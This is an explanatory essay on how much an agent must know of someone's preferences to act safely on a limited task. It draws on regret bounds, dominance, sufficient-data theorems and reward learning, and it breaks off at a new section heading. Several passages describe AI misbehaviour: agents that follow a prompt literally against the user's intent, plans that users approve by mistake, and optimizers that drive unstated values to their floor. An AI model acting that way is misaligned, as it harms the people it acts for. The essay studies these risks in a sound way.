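# How much an agent must know about a person's preferences before it is safe to act on a limited task

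## What does it mean to know enough of someone's preferences?

People often let others make choices for them. A travel agent books a seat, a doctor recommends a test, and a language model with a browser and a payment card may now do the booking. Anyone or anything that acts for someone else (the *agent*) has only a partial picture of what that person wants, because nobody has written all of it down. For many tasks, a partial picture is enough. When an agent is choosing among three flights, the traveller's views on opera or inheritance make no difference, but their views on nonrefundable tickets may matter. The difficulty is working out, before acting, which gaps in the agent's knowledge could cause harm.

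The gaps are easiest to study in a *bounded task*, which has a stated goal, a limited set of *options* (the actions or plans open to the agent) and an end. Booking one flight is a bounded task, unlike a standing mandate to improve the world. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) uses nearly the same idea, called a "decision scenario", which is a setting with a fixed set of choices whose effects the system knows, at least as probabilities. Boutilier observed that making the best decision in such a setting usually does not require full knowledge of the user's preferences. One reason is that some outcomes cannot happen there, so the user's feelings about them do not affect the choice.

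### Where the question arose

Decision analysis, which helps people make hard choices by spelling out the probabilities and values involved, addressed this problem early. Its basic tool is the *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. When an option has several possible outcomes, the analyst multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds the results to get the option's *expected utility*, then recommends the option with the highest total. This method assumes that someone can get these numbers from the person.

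*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) examines this problem in prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one raises it more. An outcome combines the test, the state of the fetus, a possible loss of the pregnancy, what the mother knows and whether she can conceive later. More than 70 combinations remain after excluding those that do not occur in practice. The classic way to put a number on a health outcome is to ask whether the patient would take a pill that cures it with some probability and otherwise kills painlessly, then to vary the probability until the answer changes. This has to be repeated for each outcome. People tire, many contradict themselves, and different methods give different numbers for the same person.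 The paper concludes that eliciting anyone's exact utility function is "virtually impossible". The usual clinical shortcut, a single utility function for everybody, was no better. It led to the advice that all women over 35 should have a test, although the best choice in the paper's model depended heavily on how the individual woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

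The question also arises in AI safety research. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room holds many other breakable things, and an objective that covers only one aspect of the room may implicitly give the rest no weight. Knocking over the vase is a *side effect*, a change that was not part of the task. Some side effects are welcome or neutral. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that bad ones can occur even when the agent's goal is what its owner wanted, and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept going, smearing the mess around the house.

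*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover. In the paper's experiment, 267 American adults chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for a language-model agent that would choose for them. An agent given 13 of a subject's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, while an agent given only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. The gap between 74% and 71% is small, and the result may not apply to flights, but the written instructions left out some of the subjects' preferences.

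### Three fares

Suppose a traveller needs to get to another city, and an agent finds three fares that differ only in price and hours of travel. Let *v* be the value, in dollars, of an hour of the traveller's time to them. The total cost of a fare is its price plus *v* times its hours, and the best fare is the one with the lowest total.

| Fare | Price | Hours | Total if v = 10 | Total if v = 50 | Total if v = 150 |
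|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 9 | $290 | $650 | $1,550 |
| B | $260 | 6 | $320 | $560 | $1,160 |
| C | $400 | 5 | $450 | $650 | $1,150 |

Fare B costs $60 more than A and saves three hours, so it is better than A when an hour is worth more than $20. Fare C costs $140 more than B and saves one more hour, so it is better than B only when an hour is worth more than $140. So A is best when *v* is below 20, B when *v* is between 20 and 140, and C when *v* is above 140. A and B tie at 20, and B and C tie at 140.

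The middle range is wide enough that an agent can correctly book B without knowing whether the traveller's hour is worth $35 or $75. Official figures also fall inside it. *Treatment of Time*, a chapter of the 2024 guide to economic values that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes for cost-benefit analysis, puts an hour of air travel at $31.00 to $46.50 for personal trips and $50.60 to $75.80 for business trips, in 2015 dollars. The top business figure would have to rise by about 85% before C became the better choice. The chapter also tells analysts to check whether their conclusion changes anywhere in the range, and the agent needs to make the same check.

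But an agent that takes an order for "the cheapest flight" literally in effect assumes *v* = 0 and books A. If the traveller's time is worth $47.10 an hour, the FAA's all-purpose figure, A is $81.30 worse than B.

### Enough for what?

The *plausible utility functions* are all those that fit what the person has told the agent or what the agent has observed. With the fares they differ only in *v*, so a range for *v* describes the whole set. The *regret* of an option is how much worse it is than the best available one, by the person's true utility function. The agent does not know which function that is, but it can work out the regret under each plausible one. Writing *X* for the options and *u* for a utility function, the regret of option *x* is

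$$R(x,u)=\max_{y\in X}u(y)-u(x).$$

The agent can then look for the largest regret that *x* could have over the whole plausible set *U*. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, describe this as letting an adversary pick the user's utility function, within the limits of what the system knows, after the system has made its choice. If the agent can live with a loss of up to ε, its knowledge is sufficient when

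$$\min_{x\in X}\;\max_{u\in U}R(x,u)\le\varepsilon.$$

In words: some single option stays within ε of the best, whichever plausible utility function is the true one. *RIGA* (2023) notes the limiting case, in which the left-hand side is zero and the option that achieves it is optimal by the person's own preferences, even though the agent still does not know what those preferences are. (The same quantity can also tell an agent when to stop asking questions.)

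For fare B the regret is 60 − 3*v* dollars when *v* is below 20, zero between 20 and 140, and *v* − 140 above that. An agent that must find the best fare therefore needs to know that *v* lies between 20 and 140. With a tolerance of $60, the agent needs to know almost nothing about the traveller, only that *v* lies between 0 and 200.

Suppose fare B sells out. Fare A is better than C only if the traveller values an hour at less than $50, and the FAA's all-purpose range, $38.90 to $58.30, includes values on both sides of that. The traveller and the agent's knowledge are unchanged, but knowledge that settled the choice among three fares no longer settles the choice between these two. The agent could lose up to $33.20 by booking A and up to $44.40 by booking C. If it can tolerate a loss of $40, it may book A without learning more, but if it can tolerate only $20, it has to find out more.

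An agent's knowledge of a person's preferences can therefore be enough only for a particular set of options and a particular standard of safety.

Several lines of work agree that knowledge is sufficient for a task when what remains unknown would not change the best decision. *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025) defines this for problems in which costs add up linearly. A dataset is sufficient if any two cost profiles that fit the prior knowledge, and that the data cannot tell apart, have the same best decisions. In one example, an employer must decide in advance which candidates to interview. The interviews suffice if their results, together with the résumés, determine whom to hire, even if the exact merit of many candidates remains unknown. The paper contrasts this with the older theory of the statistician David Blackwell, which ranks one source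 of information above another only if it does at least as well in *every* task. An agent that books one flight has no reason to meet that much stricter standard.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the relation into a rule for language-model agents. For each preference ordering that fits the request, the agent lists the acceptable actions. If some action is on every list, the agent takes it. If every list has entries but no action is on all of them, the agent asks. In the paper's example, a group choosing an apartment has left one comparison open. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent doesn't need to ask about that comparison. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute limit, learning more about the group's preferences won't help, and the agent should propose relaxing a limit instead.

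Knowledge that is only just enough to choose among the current options may not be enough once those options change. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people how to weigh the goals of heart transplant allocation, such as survival after the operation against deaths on the waiting list. Because the feasible policies shift with donor supply and clinical practice, they had participants compare hypothetical outcomes rather than today's policies, and learned weights that can be applied to later sets of policies. This took about 40 questions per participant, which seems reasonable for a hospital system but would be far too many for buying a plane ticket.

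All these guarantees hold only if the true utility function is among the plausible ones. A student who would wait in an airport for $5 an hour falls outside the FAA's ranges, and for that student B is $45 worse than A. The traveller may also care about something the model leaves out. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models* (2026) tests assistants on a flight task in which each user has unknown weights on departure time and number of stops as well as on price and duration. An agent that reasons about *v* alone can compute a regret of zero and still book a 4 a.m. departure for someone who would have paid a great deal to avoid it.

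### Two standards of safety

So far, "safe" has meant that regret stays below a tolerance. It can also mean that the agent makes no change the person would forbid. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) build this second standard into a planner in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They sort the features of the agent's surroundings into free features, which the agent knows it may change; locked features, which it knows it must not change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the person says otherwise.

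Their test case is a robot that must turn off a switch in another room as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. A slower one goes around some boxes and requires opening a door. Suppose the user has permitted opening the door but has not mentioned the carpet. The carpet route has no regret when judged by speed, but the user may well forbid it. The door route breaks no rule, but it is the slowest of the four routes in the example. If the user turns out not to mind a dirty carpet, the door route has regret because the robot has wasted time.

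The two standards differ even if the agent has a complete utility function, which would include the carpet and so count dirtying it as regret. A tolerance permits small losses of every kind, but people sometimes forbid things that would cause them only a small loss. Imagine that fare B is available only to members of the airline's loyalty scheme, and that the traveller never lets anyone open accounts in their name. If pressed, they might put the nuisance at $15, so an agent with a tolerance of $60 signs them up, and they are rightly annoyed. An agent can also avoid every forbidden change and still choose badly. For a traveller whose hour is worth $30, booking fare C changes nothing that it shouldn't but wastes $110, and an agent that books no flight at all also makes no forbidden changes.

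The permission standard has a practical advantage because the agent does not have to know how much the person minds. But it is limited by Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the agent has a complete model of its surroundings, one that at least lists the carpet among the things that could change. A robot whose model omits the cat cannot treat the cat as locked.

### Options that unfold over time

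The robot's route takes a series of actions, whereas buying a fare takes only one. Much of the theory on partly known preferences describes tasks like the robot's as a *Markov decision process*, which has four main parts. A *state* is a full account of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, which doors are open and whether the carpet is clean. In each state the agent can take certain *actions*. Each action leads to each possible next state with some *chance*, which depends only on the present state and the action. (In the robot's case every action has one sure result.) Each action in each state also brings a *reward*, a number that measures how good or bad that step is. Later rewards usually count for a little less than earlier ones.

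A plan for such a process is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, and its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. The options are now policies instead of fares, and the agent has partial knowledge of the reward function instead of *v*. Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen one. There are also many more options, since even ten states with four actions in each allow more than a million policies.

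Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, explain why the rewards are the hard part to specify. The chances are often the same for every user, and a system can learn them from data. Rewards differ from person to person, and each person has to turn likes and dislikes into exact numbers for every state and action. It is also easy to confuse how good a state is in itself with how good it is as a step to something else. Someone may rate "standing at the open door" highly only because the switch is behind it, and a planner that adds this rating to the reward for reaching the switch counts the same benefit twice. But Regan and Boutilier found that loose bounds on the rewards are often enough to find an optimal or nearly optimal policy, partly because the bounds and the chances together can show that whole regions of the state space are worse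 than others, so the exact rewards in those worse regions don't matter.

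## Which preferences can change the best choice?

An agent can settle some choices without knowing any trade-offs. Suppose a fourth fare, D, costs $290 and takes 7 hours. Fare B costs $260 and takes 6 hours, so nobody who dislikes spending money and time would take D, whatever an hour is worth to them. B *dominates* D, meaning B is at least as good on everything the person could care about and better on something. The agent can drop D without asking the traveller anything, but it has to know what the traveller could care about. If D stops in a city where the traveller's sister lives, B may no longer dominate it.

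Removing dominated options usually leaves several to choose from. Keeney and Raiffa (2014), in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*, observe that an analyst can often drop some dominated options, but that often no option beats all the others on every objective. None of the fares A, B and C dominates another, because each faster fare costs more.

An option can also be undominated and still never be the best choice. For example, fare E costs $350 and takes 5.5 hours. It is faster than B and cheaper than C, so neither dominates it. But E beats B only if an hour is worth more than $180, and it beats C only if an hour is worth less than $100. No value of *v* (the value of the traveller's hour) meets both conditions. An option is *potentially optimal* if at least one plausible utility function makes it best. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* treats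 this as a separate question from dominance. E is not potentially optimal if every hour counts the same. But it is the best choice for a traveller who must arrive within 5.5 hours, because it is the cheapest fare that arrives in time.

### Choosing between risky options

Similar reasoning works when the agent doesn't know how an option will turn out. Suppose three routes cost the same and differ only in their likely delays.

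| Route | On time | 1 hour late | 2 hours late | 4 hours late | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 1.0 hour |
| South | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 1.4 hours |
| Shuttle | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 hour |

North is better than South for anyone who likes to arrive earlier. It has a 60% chance of being on time, against 50% for South, and a 90% chance of being at most two hours late, against 80%. Whatever delay the traveller picks as a limit, North is at least as likely to stay within it. This relation is called *first-order stochastic dominance*. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, define it through utility functions. A gamble *G* dominates a gamble *H* in this sense if

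$$\mathbb{E}[u(G)]\ge\mathbb{E}[u(H)]\quad\text{for every increasing function }u,$$

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value and higher outcomes are better. The set of plausible utility functions can therefore include everybody who prefers more to less, and the choice between *G* and *H* is still settled. (On a particular day South may well arrive first. The dominance is between the chances.)

This test can't rank Shuttle against North, because Shuttle is never on time but never more than an hour late. *Second-order stochastic dominance* narrows the set to utility functions that are increasing and *concave*, meaning that each further gain adds no more utility than the one before. For delays, each further hour late hurts at least as much as the previous hour. A traveller with such preferences finds a certain delay of one hour at least as good as a gamble that averages one hour. Shuttle therefore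 dominates North in the second-order sense, and it also dominates South, whose average delay is longer. An agent that knows only that the traveller likes to be early and dislikes risk can book Shuttle. Economists and others have used these rules widely since 1969–1970, according to the survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility*.

The assumption that a particular person dislikes risk can still be wrong. A traveller whose connection leaves half an hour after the scheduled arrival will miss it whether they are one hour late or four. They should take North because it gives them a 60% chance of making the connection, while Shuttle gives them none.

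Sometimes the person's circumstances make their attitude to risk irrelevant. A cautious person might refuse a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $10, even though it gains $1 on average. But most people already live with much larger risks, such as losing their job or a fall in the price of their house. Pomatto and colleagues prove that whenever one gamble has a higher average than another, there is some independent background risk that, when added to both, makes the first gamble first-order dominate the second. For the coin toss, they construct a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525. It is 99% an ordinary bell curve, and the remaining 1% gives it heavier tails. Anyone who faces that background risk and prefers more total wealth to less should accept the toss, however cautious they are.

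The theorem guarantees only that some suitable background risk exists, and that risk must have heavy tails. So an agent that relied on it would need to know a good deal about the person's finances instead of their attitude to risk, and would have to be right that the person cares only about their total wealth. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, independently found a related result and pointed out that background uncertainty produces dominance much less readily when an option's higher average depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. An agent therefore can't easily use this argument to justify taking a long shot with someone else's money.

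Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, argues that any decision rule that respects weak and stochastic dominance should count as rational, because a person only needs to make a reasonable choice from the options they actually face. That standard is sensible for someone choosing for themselves, but it isn't enough for an agent choosing for somebody else. Fares A, B and C all meet it, but only one is best for a given traveller (unless there is a tie), so the agent has to learn something about that traveller's trade-offs.

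### Which trade-offs the agent has to learn

Bennouna and colleagues, whose idea of a sufficient dataset came up earlier, give an exact answer for one class of problems. Each option is a list of amounts *x*, such as dollars, hours and bags. The person has a list of costs *c*, one for each unit of each thing, and the total cost of an option is $c^\top x$, which means each amount times its cost, added up. The agent wants the option with the lowest total. It knows the set of options *X*, which is bounded and described by linear equations and inequalities. It doesn't know *c*, only that *c* lies in some set *C*, which plays the part of the plausible utility functions. (A choice among three separate fares fits this setting, because a linear total over mixtures of the fares is always lowest at one of the fares themselves.)

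To learn more, the agent can ask questions. Each question is also a list of amounts, *q*, and the answer is the exact value of $c^\top q$. "How much worse is fare A than fare B for you, in dollars?" is a question of this kind. In symbols, the questions are sufficient if some rule $\hat X$ turns the answers into the right set of best options:

$$\hat X(c^\top q_1,\dots,c^\top q_N)=\arg\min_{x\in X}c^\top x\quad\text{for every }c\in C.$$

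Now let $X^*(C)$ be the potentially optimal options, those that are best for at least one *c* in *C*. If *C* is open and convex (it has no edge points and no gaps), the questions are sufficient if and only if

$$\operatorname{span}\{x-y: x,y\in X^*(C)\}\subseteq\operatorname{span}\{q_1,\dots,q_N\}.$$

The *span* of a set of lists is everything one can make by scaling and adding them. The span of the agent's questions must include every difference between two options that could each turn out best. These differences are the decision-relevant directions, and the agent doesn't need to know anything else about the person's costs.

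Such questions are enough for the agent to find the best option. If it can build the difference *x* − *y* for every pair of contenders from its questions, it can work out from the answers which of the two the person prefers and by how much. It can then rank all the contenders, and the best option is certain to be one of them.

The questions must cover every one of these differences. Suppose they miss one. Because *C* has no gaps, the costs can change gradually within it from a point where one contender wins to a point where another wins, and somewhere on the way two options must tie. Bennouna and colleagues show that at least one such tie involves a difference that the questions miss. Because *C* is also open, the costs at that tie can change slightly without leaving *C*, in a way that affects this difference but none of the answers. This change breaks the tie in favour of one option, and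 the opposite change breaks it in favour of the other. The agent gets the same answers in both cases, so no rule can choose correctly in both.

If the agent has no prior knowledge of the person's preferences, *C* contains every possible list of costs, and the questions have to cover the differences between all the feasible options. If they miss one, the possible loss has no limit. For any rule the agent might follow and any sum *K*, there is a person for whom the rule picks an option at least *K* worse than the best, because the cost along the missed direction can be arbitrarily large without changing any of the person's answers. An agent that knows a traveller's value of time to the cent, but has never asked about their severe peanut allergy, is in this position when only one of the flights serves peanuts.

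### The fares again

Suppose the agent knows that the traveller values an hour of their time at between $10 and $100. Fare C is best only above $140, so the choice is between A and B. A is $60 cheaper but takes three hours longer, so the agent only needs to know whether the traveller would rather save the $60 or the three hours.

If all three fares include a suitcase, the traveller's preferences about luggage make no difference, however strong they are. Suppose A and B emit the same amount of carbon dioxide and C emits 80 kg less. Emissions then don't affect the choice between A and B, but a traveller who cares enough about them might prefer C. Even at $100 an hour, C beats B only if the traveller would pay more than 50 cents to avoid a kilogram of emissions, or $500 a tonne. If the agent can rule that out, it can ignore C and emissions as well as luggage. If it can't, C could still be the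 best choice, and the agent has a second trade-off to learn.

The original theorem doesn't strictly cover this example, because it requires a set of plausible costs that allows small changes in every direction. Here the value of a dollar is fixed, so the plausible costs lie along a line. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to sets like this. Under the extended condition, the agent must be able to build the relevant differences from its questions combined with what it already knows. The agent already knows what $60 is worth, so it only has to learn about the hours. It can ask the traveller to compare A with B, or ask what an hour is worth. It could also use the exact amount the traveller was willing to pay to save time on a different trip.

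The savings can be large when there are many unknowns. In the hiring example, an employer must pick 20 people out of 100 using résumés that list grades and years of experience. Bennouna and colleagues computed how many candidates the employer must interview to be sure of choosing the best 20. When the résumés predicted a candidate's value closely, 8 interviews were enough. As the predictions became less precise, the number rose to 24, 31 and then 52. The employer only had to interview candidates in the middle, because the strongest on paper were always hired and the weakest never were. The 2026 paper gives a similar example of a city planning a subway line. Surveying each possible stretch could take engineers months, but they are unlikely to need surveys of the far south if both ends of the line are in the north.

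### What the theorem assumes

Linearity is a strong assumption about people. It requires the tenth hour of travel to be exactly as bad as the first, and it doesn't allow one feature to change the value of another. Many travellers don't mind a long layover during the day but hate the same layover at night. The agent can sometimes handle this by treating "night layover" as a separate feature with its own weight, but only if it has identified that feature beforehand.

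The condition that *C* is open and convex excludes cases where people come in a few distinct types. Suppose every traveller is either a student whose hour is worth $15 or a consultant whose hour is worth $90. Any question that tells the two apart is enough to choose between A and B, even a question about hotels from which the difference between the fares can't be constructed. The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary here.

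The theorem also assumes exact answers. Bennouna and colleagues prove that small enough errors do no harm, but how small they must be depends on the person. If an hour is worth $75 to the traveller, the agent can underestimate it by $50 and still book the right fare. If an hour is worth $21, underestimating it by $2 makes the agent book the wrong one.

The theorem also assumes that the agent must find the best option, not just a nearly best one. Bennouna and colleagues leave approximate optimality for later work, but this assumption may matter more in practice than the others. With *v* between $10 and $100, the largest regret from booking B is $30, when an hour is worth $10. An agent that can tolerate $30 of regret can therefore book B without asking anything, even though the theorem requires a question.

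Finally, the agent must choose all its questions before it hears any answers. That suits an employer who has to schedule interviews in advance, but an agent in a conversation can use each answer to choose the next question and may need fewer of them. The definition of a sufficient dataset also requires the same questions to work for every person in *C*. *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) introduces a weaker condition called *pointwise sufficiency*, partly because a questionnaire that works for everybody is hard to compute. It requires only that all the costs that still fit *this* person's answers lead to the same best options. A traveller who says that an hour is worth "somewhere between $50 and $80" has told the agent enough, but if the answer is "between $15 and $30", which is just as precise, the agent still doesn't know whether to book A or B.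 The weaker condition is the relevant one for an agent with one client and one task. *Solving Linear and Integer Programs Faster Using Data* (2026) instead learns the relevant directions from a sample of earlier cases.

### Preferences learned from behaviour

People don't always answer questions in dollars. An agent may have to work out what someone wants by watching what they do, or by showing them two courses of action and asking which is better. In *reward learning*, a system uses data like this to infer the reward function of a Markov decision process. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from the fact that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the amount of data is unlimited. They call this the *ambiguity* of the data source. Whether it matters depends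 on what the agent will use the reward function for. Write *f*(*R*) for the data that a person with reward function *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) for the thing the agent wants to compute, such as the best policies. The agent's use of the reward function *tolerates* the ambiguity if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Longrightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)\quad\text{for all }R_1,R_2.$$

This condition has the same form as the one for a sufficient dataset, with reward functions in place of costs, and it doesn't require the answers to be linear.

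Some ambiguity is always harmless. Recall the robot that has to go through a door to reach a switch. Suppose $R_2$ is the same as $R_1$ except that it adds a bonus when the robot reaches the door and takes it back when the robot leaves. In symbols,

$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and ends up in state *s′*, Φ gives each state a number and γ is the discount on later rewards. The additions cancel along any route, except for an amount fixed by the starting state. The best policies are therefore the same under $R_1$ and $R_2$, and an agent that needs only a best policy loses nothing by confusing them.

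Other gaps can change the best choice, such as not knowing how strong a preference is. Suppose a traveller always ranks arriving on time above arriving one hour late, and one hour late above four. The agent can't tell from this consistent ranking whether to book North or Shuttle, because that depends on how much worse each delay is. Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons like these are too ambiguous to identify the best policy when chance is involved, while most of the other data sources they studied are adequate. Comparisons with mistakes in them can be more informative. In a standard model of human error, people choose wrongly more often when two options are close in value, so the agent can infer the strength of a preference from the rate of mistakes. But this only works with a great deal of data and if people make mistakes exactly as the model assumes, which they rarely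 do.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a full record of someone's optimal behaviour is enough to find a best policy in the same environment. Outside trivial cases, though, it isn't guaranteed to show how the person would rank the other policies. Similarly, seeing a traveller choose option B over A and C doesn't show whether they would take A or C if B sold out.

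### When the options change

Adding an option can have the same effect as losing one. Suppose the agent has asked about A and B, and the traveller would rather save three hours than $60. Their hour must be worth between $20 and $100, so B is the best of the three fares. Then the airline releases a new fare at $330 that also takes 5 hours. It beats B if an hour is worth more than $70, so the agent no longer knows enough to choose. The agent asked about the right trade-off, but it learned only a range, and $70 falls inside it. If it had learned the exact value of an hour, it could have decided at once.

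A fare that takes 6 hours, costs $190 and includes no suitcase is $70 cheaper than B and takes just as long. The choice between them depends entirely on what the suitcase is worth to the traveller, so even an exact value for the traveller's time wouldn't help. The agent had no reason to ask about luggage while every fare included it. If it books B, the traveller overpays by at most $70, but the loss from booking the cheaper fare has no such limit, because the suitcase might hold the equipment that the trip is for.

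An agent with fewer options can need more information. Bennouna and colleagues repeated their hiring calculation with an extra rule that limited the employer to eight hires from each of several experience groups. The rule only removed possible choices, but with the least reliable résumés, the number of interviews rose from 52 to 70. That number depends on which options are close rivals given what the employer already knows, and the rule changed the rivals.

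In tasks that unfold over time, the options can stay the same while their consequences change. A household robot might learn a person's preferences in one house and then work in another where the doors stick. Skalse and Abate prove that a small difference between environments can cause large errors. For the common ways of inferring rewards from behaviour, if the chances of moving between states differ at all, even in a single state, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly may lead to the wrong policy in the new environment. By their measure of distance, it can be as far from the true reward function as possible. The same happens if the agent discounts later rewards at a different rate from the person it watched, except where actions don't affect what happens next.

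Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance, and the person's behaviour reveals only the average reward, which is 5. The two rewards could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 1,000 and −990, since each pair averages 5. If the chances change to 60% and 40%, the averages become 6, 4 and 204, and the agent can't tell from the old data which is right. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this part of the result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome of an action. It describes the worst case. The example also assumes that rewards can be any size. If the agent knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 10, the new average must be between 4 and 6, and a small change in the environment can cause only a small error.

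## Does a limited task limit the harm from preferences left out?

The tests in the previous section assume that the agent knows what the person could care about, even if it doesn't know how much. In practice, the agent may be unaware of a preference that matters. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes how prompts to coding agents leave out constraints that the user takes for granted and alternatives they have already rejected, so the agent can follow the prompt exactly and still go against what the user intended.

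AI safety researchers disagree about whether a small task keeps the damage small. It might, since a task like fixing one bug seems to involve very little of what the user values.

### The case for small tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, distinguishes an advanced AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement from a *task-directed AI*, which follows a series of orders of limited scope. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment, sets out the case for building the task-directed kind first. The AI must be able to finish each task with bounded effort, and extra effort must not keep improving the result by the AI's own standard. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the work, and its builders can try to limit its powers to what the task needs. It may also need to know less about people's preferences.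 Describing "cure cancer" well enough that the AI doesn't kill patients or cause other side effects would still be difficult, but it might be simpler than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky thinks that building a task-directed AI instead might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, makes a similar distinction in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. In *ambitious value learning*, an AI learns what a person wants in the very long term, so that it could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow. In *narrow value learning*, it learns what the person is trying to do now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new problems. The narrow approach avoids questions that people are unsure or inconsistent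 about, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's.

Christiano himself raises the objection that a clever enough machine will find methods no human would think of, and a person's everyday goals may not show which of them are acceptable. He answers that some everyday goals still apply in unfamiliar situations, such as staying in control of AI systems, gaining resources and better understanding what one wants. An AI that helps with these goals can leave the harder questions to its users. It needs a sound concept of "control", but it doesn't have to settle cases where human intuitions conflict, and it can keep asking them as circumstances change.

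### The case against

Both of Christiano's examples require the AI to avoid side effects, either inconveniencing anyone or introducing new problems. It isn't obvious how much the AI must know to do that.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, discusses this difficulty in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. He imagines an AI with only four possible outputs, three that turn on coloured lights and a fourth that starts a nuclear war. Nobody would call this a low-impact AI. But suppose the fourth output turns on a yellow light instead, and someone's utility function assigns an enormous penalty to yellow lights in that room. By that function, starting a nuclear war would have less impact than turning on the light. The function is absurd only by human standards. We can't use physics to identify the important changes either, because strictly speaking every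 action is irreversible and its effects keep spreading. An AI told to avoid irreversible changes might protect the air currents in a room and smash the vases. Somebody has to specify which changes matter, and Armstrong suspects that this is much harder than the rest of the problem.

An agent that makes a cup of tea also makes noise, uses electricity, finishes the milk and perhaps wakes the baby. To judge whether these effects are acceptable, it has to know how people weigh them against the tea, and the list of possible effects has no obvious end. On this view, an AI that could judge side effects correctly in every situation would already know most of what people want, so limiting its task would do very little to reduce what it needs to know.

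In his post, Armstrong claims only that specifying which changes matter is "strictly easier" than specifying everything people value. People disagree bitterly about morality, but nearly all would agree that an agent should avoid breaking the vases and ignore the air currents. A house-sitter who has never met the owner can rely on this kind of agreement. She knows not to sell the piano, and she phones before letting a stranger in. But she has only ordinary powers, and a much more capable agent would have options that nobody's common sense covers.

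A commenter on the post objected that Armstrong was considering every utility function anyone could write down, and that an AI that learns the world's natural categories would probably never treat a yellow light as a catastrophe. Armstrong replied that this was his point, because someone still has to define what counts as reasonable. The commenter thought informal reasoning could justify confidence in a good outcome, but not confidence that the chance of failure is below one in a billion. So they disagree partly about how much certainty an AI's builders need.

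Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree, in a discussion below the page on task-directed AI. Christiano doubts that an instruction like "do no harm" can work unless the AI predicts what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky answers that a cautious AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He expects "avoid needless effects, and tell me about any large ones" to be much easier to specify than the whole of human value, although it would lead to some unnecessary caution and questions.

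Christiano thinks the predictions an agent needs are mostly easy, and that most mistakes would be harmless. An AI that guesses its user's instructions doesn't need a subtle theory of human values to predict that the user wouldn't order their own death. Yudkowsky worries that an AI searching hard for plans its user would approve might find one that the user approves by mistake and that kills them.

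Neither of them thinks that an agent needs all of human values to do a limited task. Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, that an AI's motives don't have to resemble human ones as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. He concedes that an AI with long-term goals might still look for the nearest harmful strategy that its other motives don't rule out.

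### A model of what gets left out

These arguments don't show how much harm an omission can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find out. It has four parts:

- **Attributes.** A state of the world *s* is a list of *L* attributes, each of which the person values. Their true utility *U*(*s*) rises with every attribute.
- **Shared resources.** A state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are in full use, increasing one attribute means reducing another. Each attribute also has a floor, a level below which it can't fall.
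- **A proxy.** The person gives a robot a goal that depends on only some of the attributes. This *proxy* rises with each attribute it includes and ignores the rest.
- **An optimizer.** The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states. In the end it raises the proxy as far as it can go, or beyond any limit if the proxy has no maximum.

The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the robot's score, so the state would not be final.

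The harm from ending at the floor depends on how low the floor is and on how the person's utility changes along the way, so it isn't always a disaster.

### A trip with no budget

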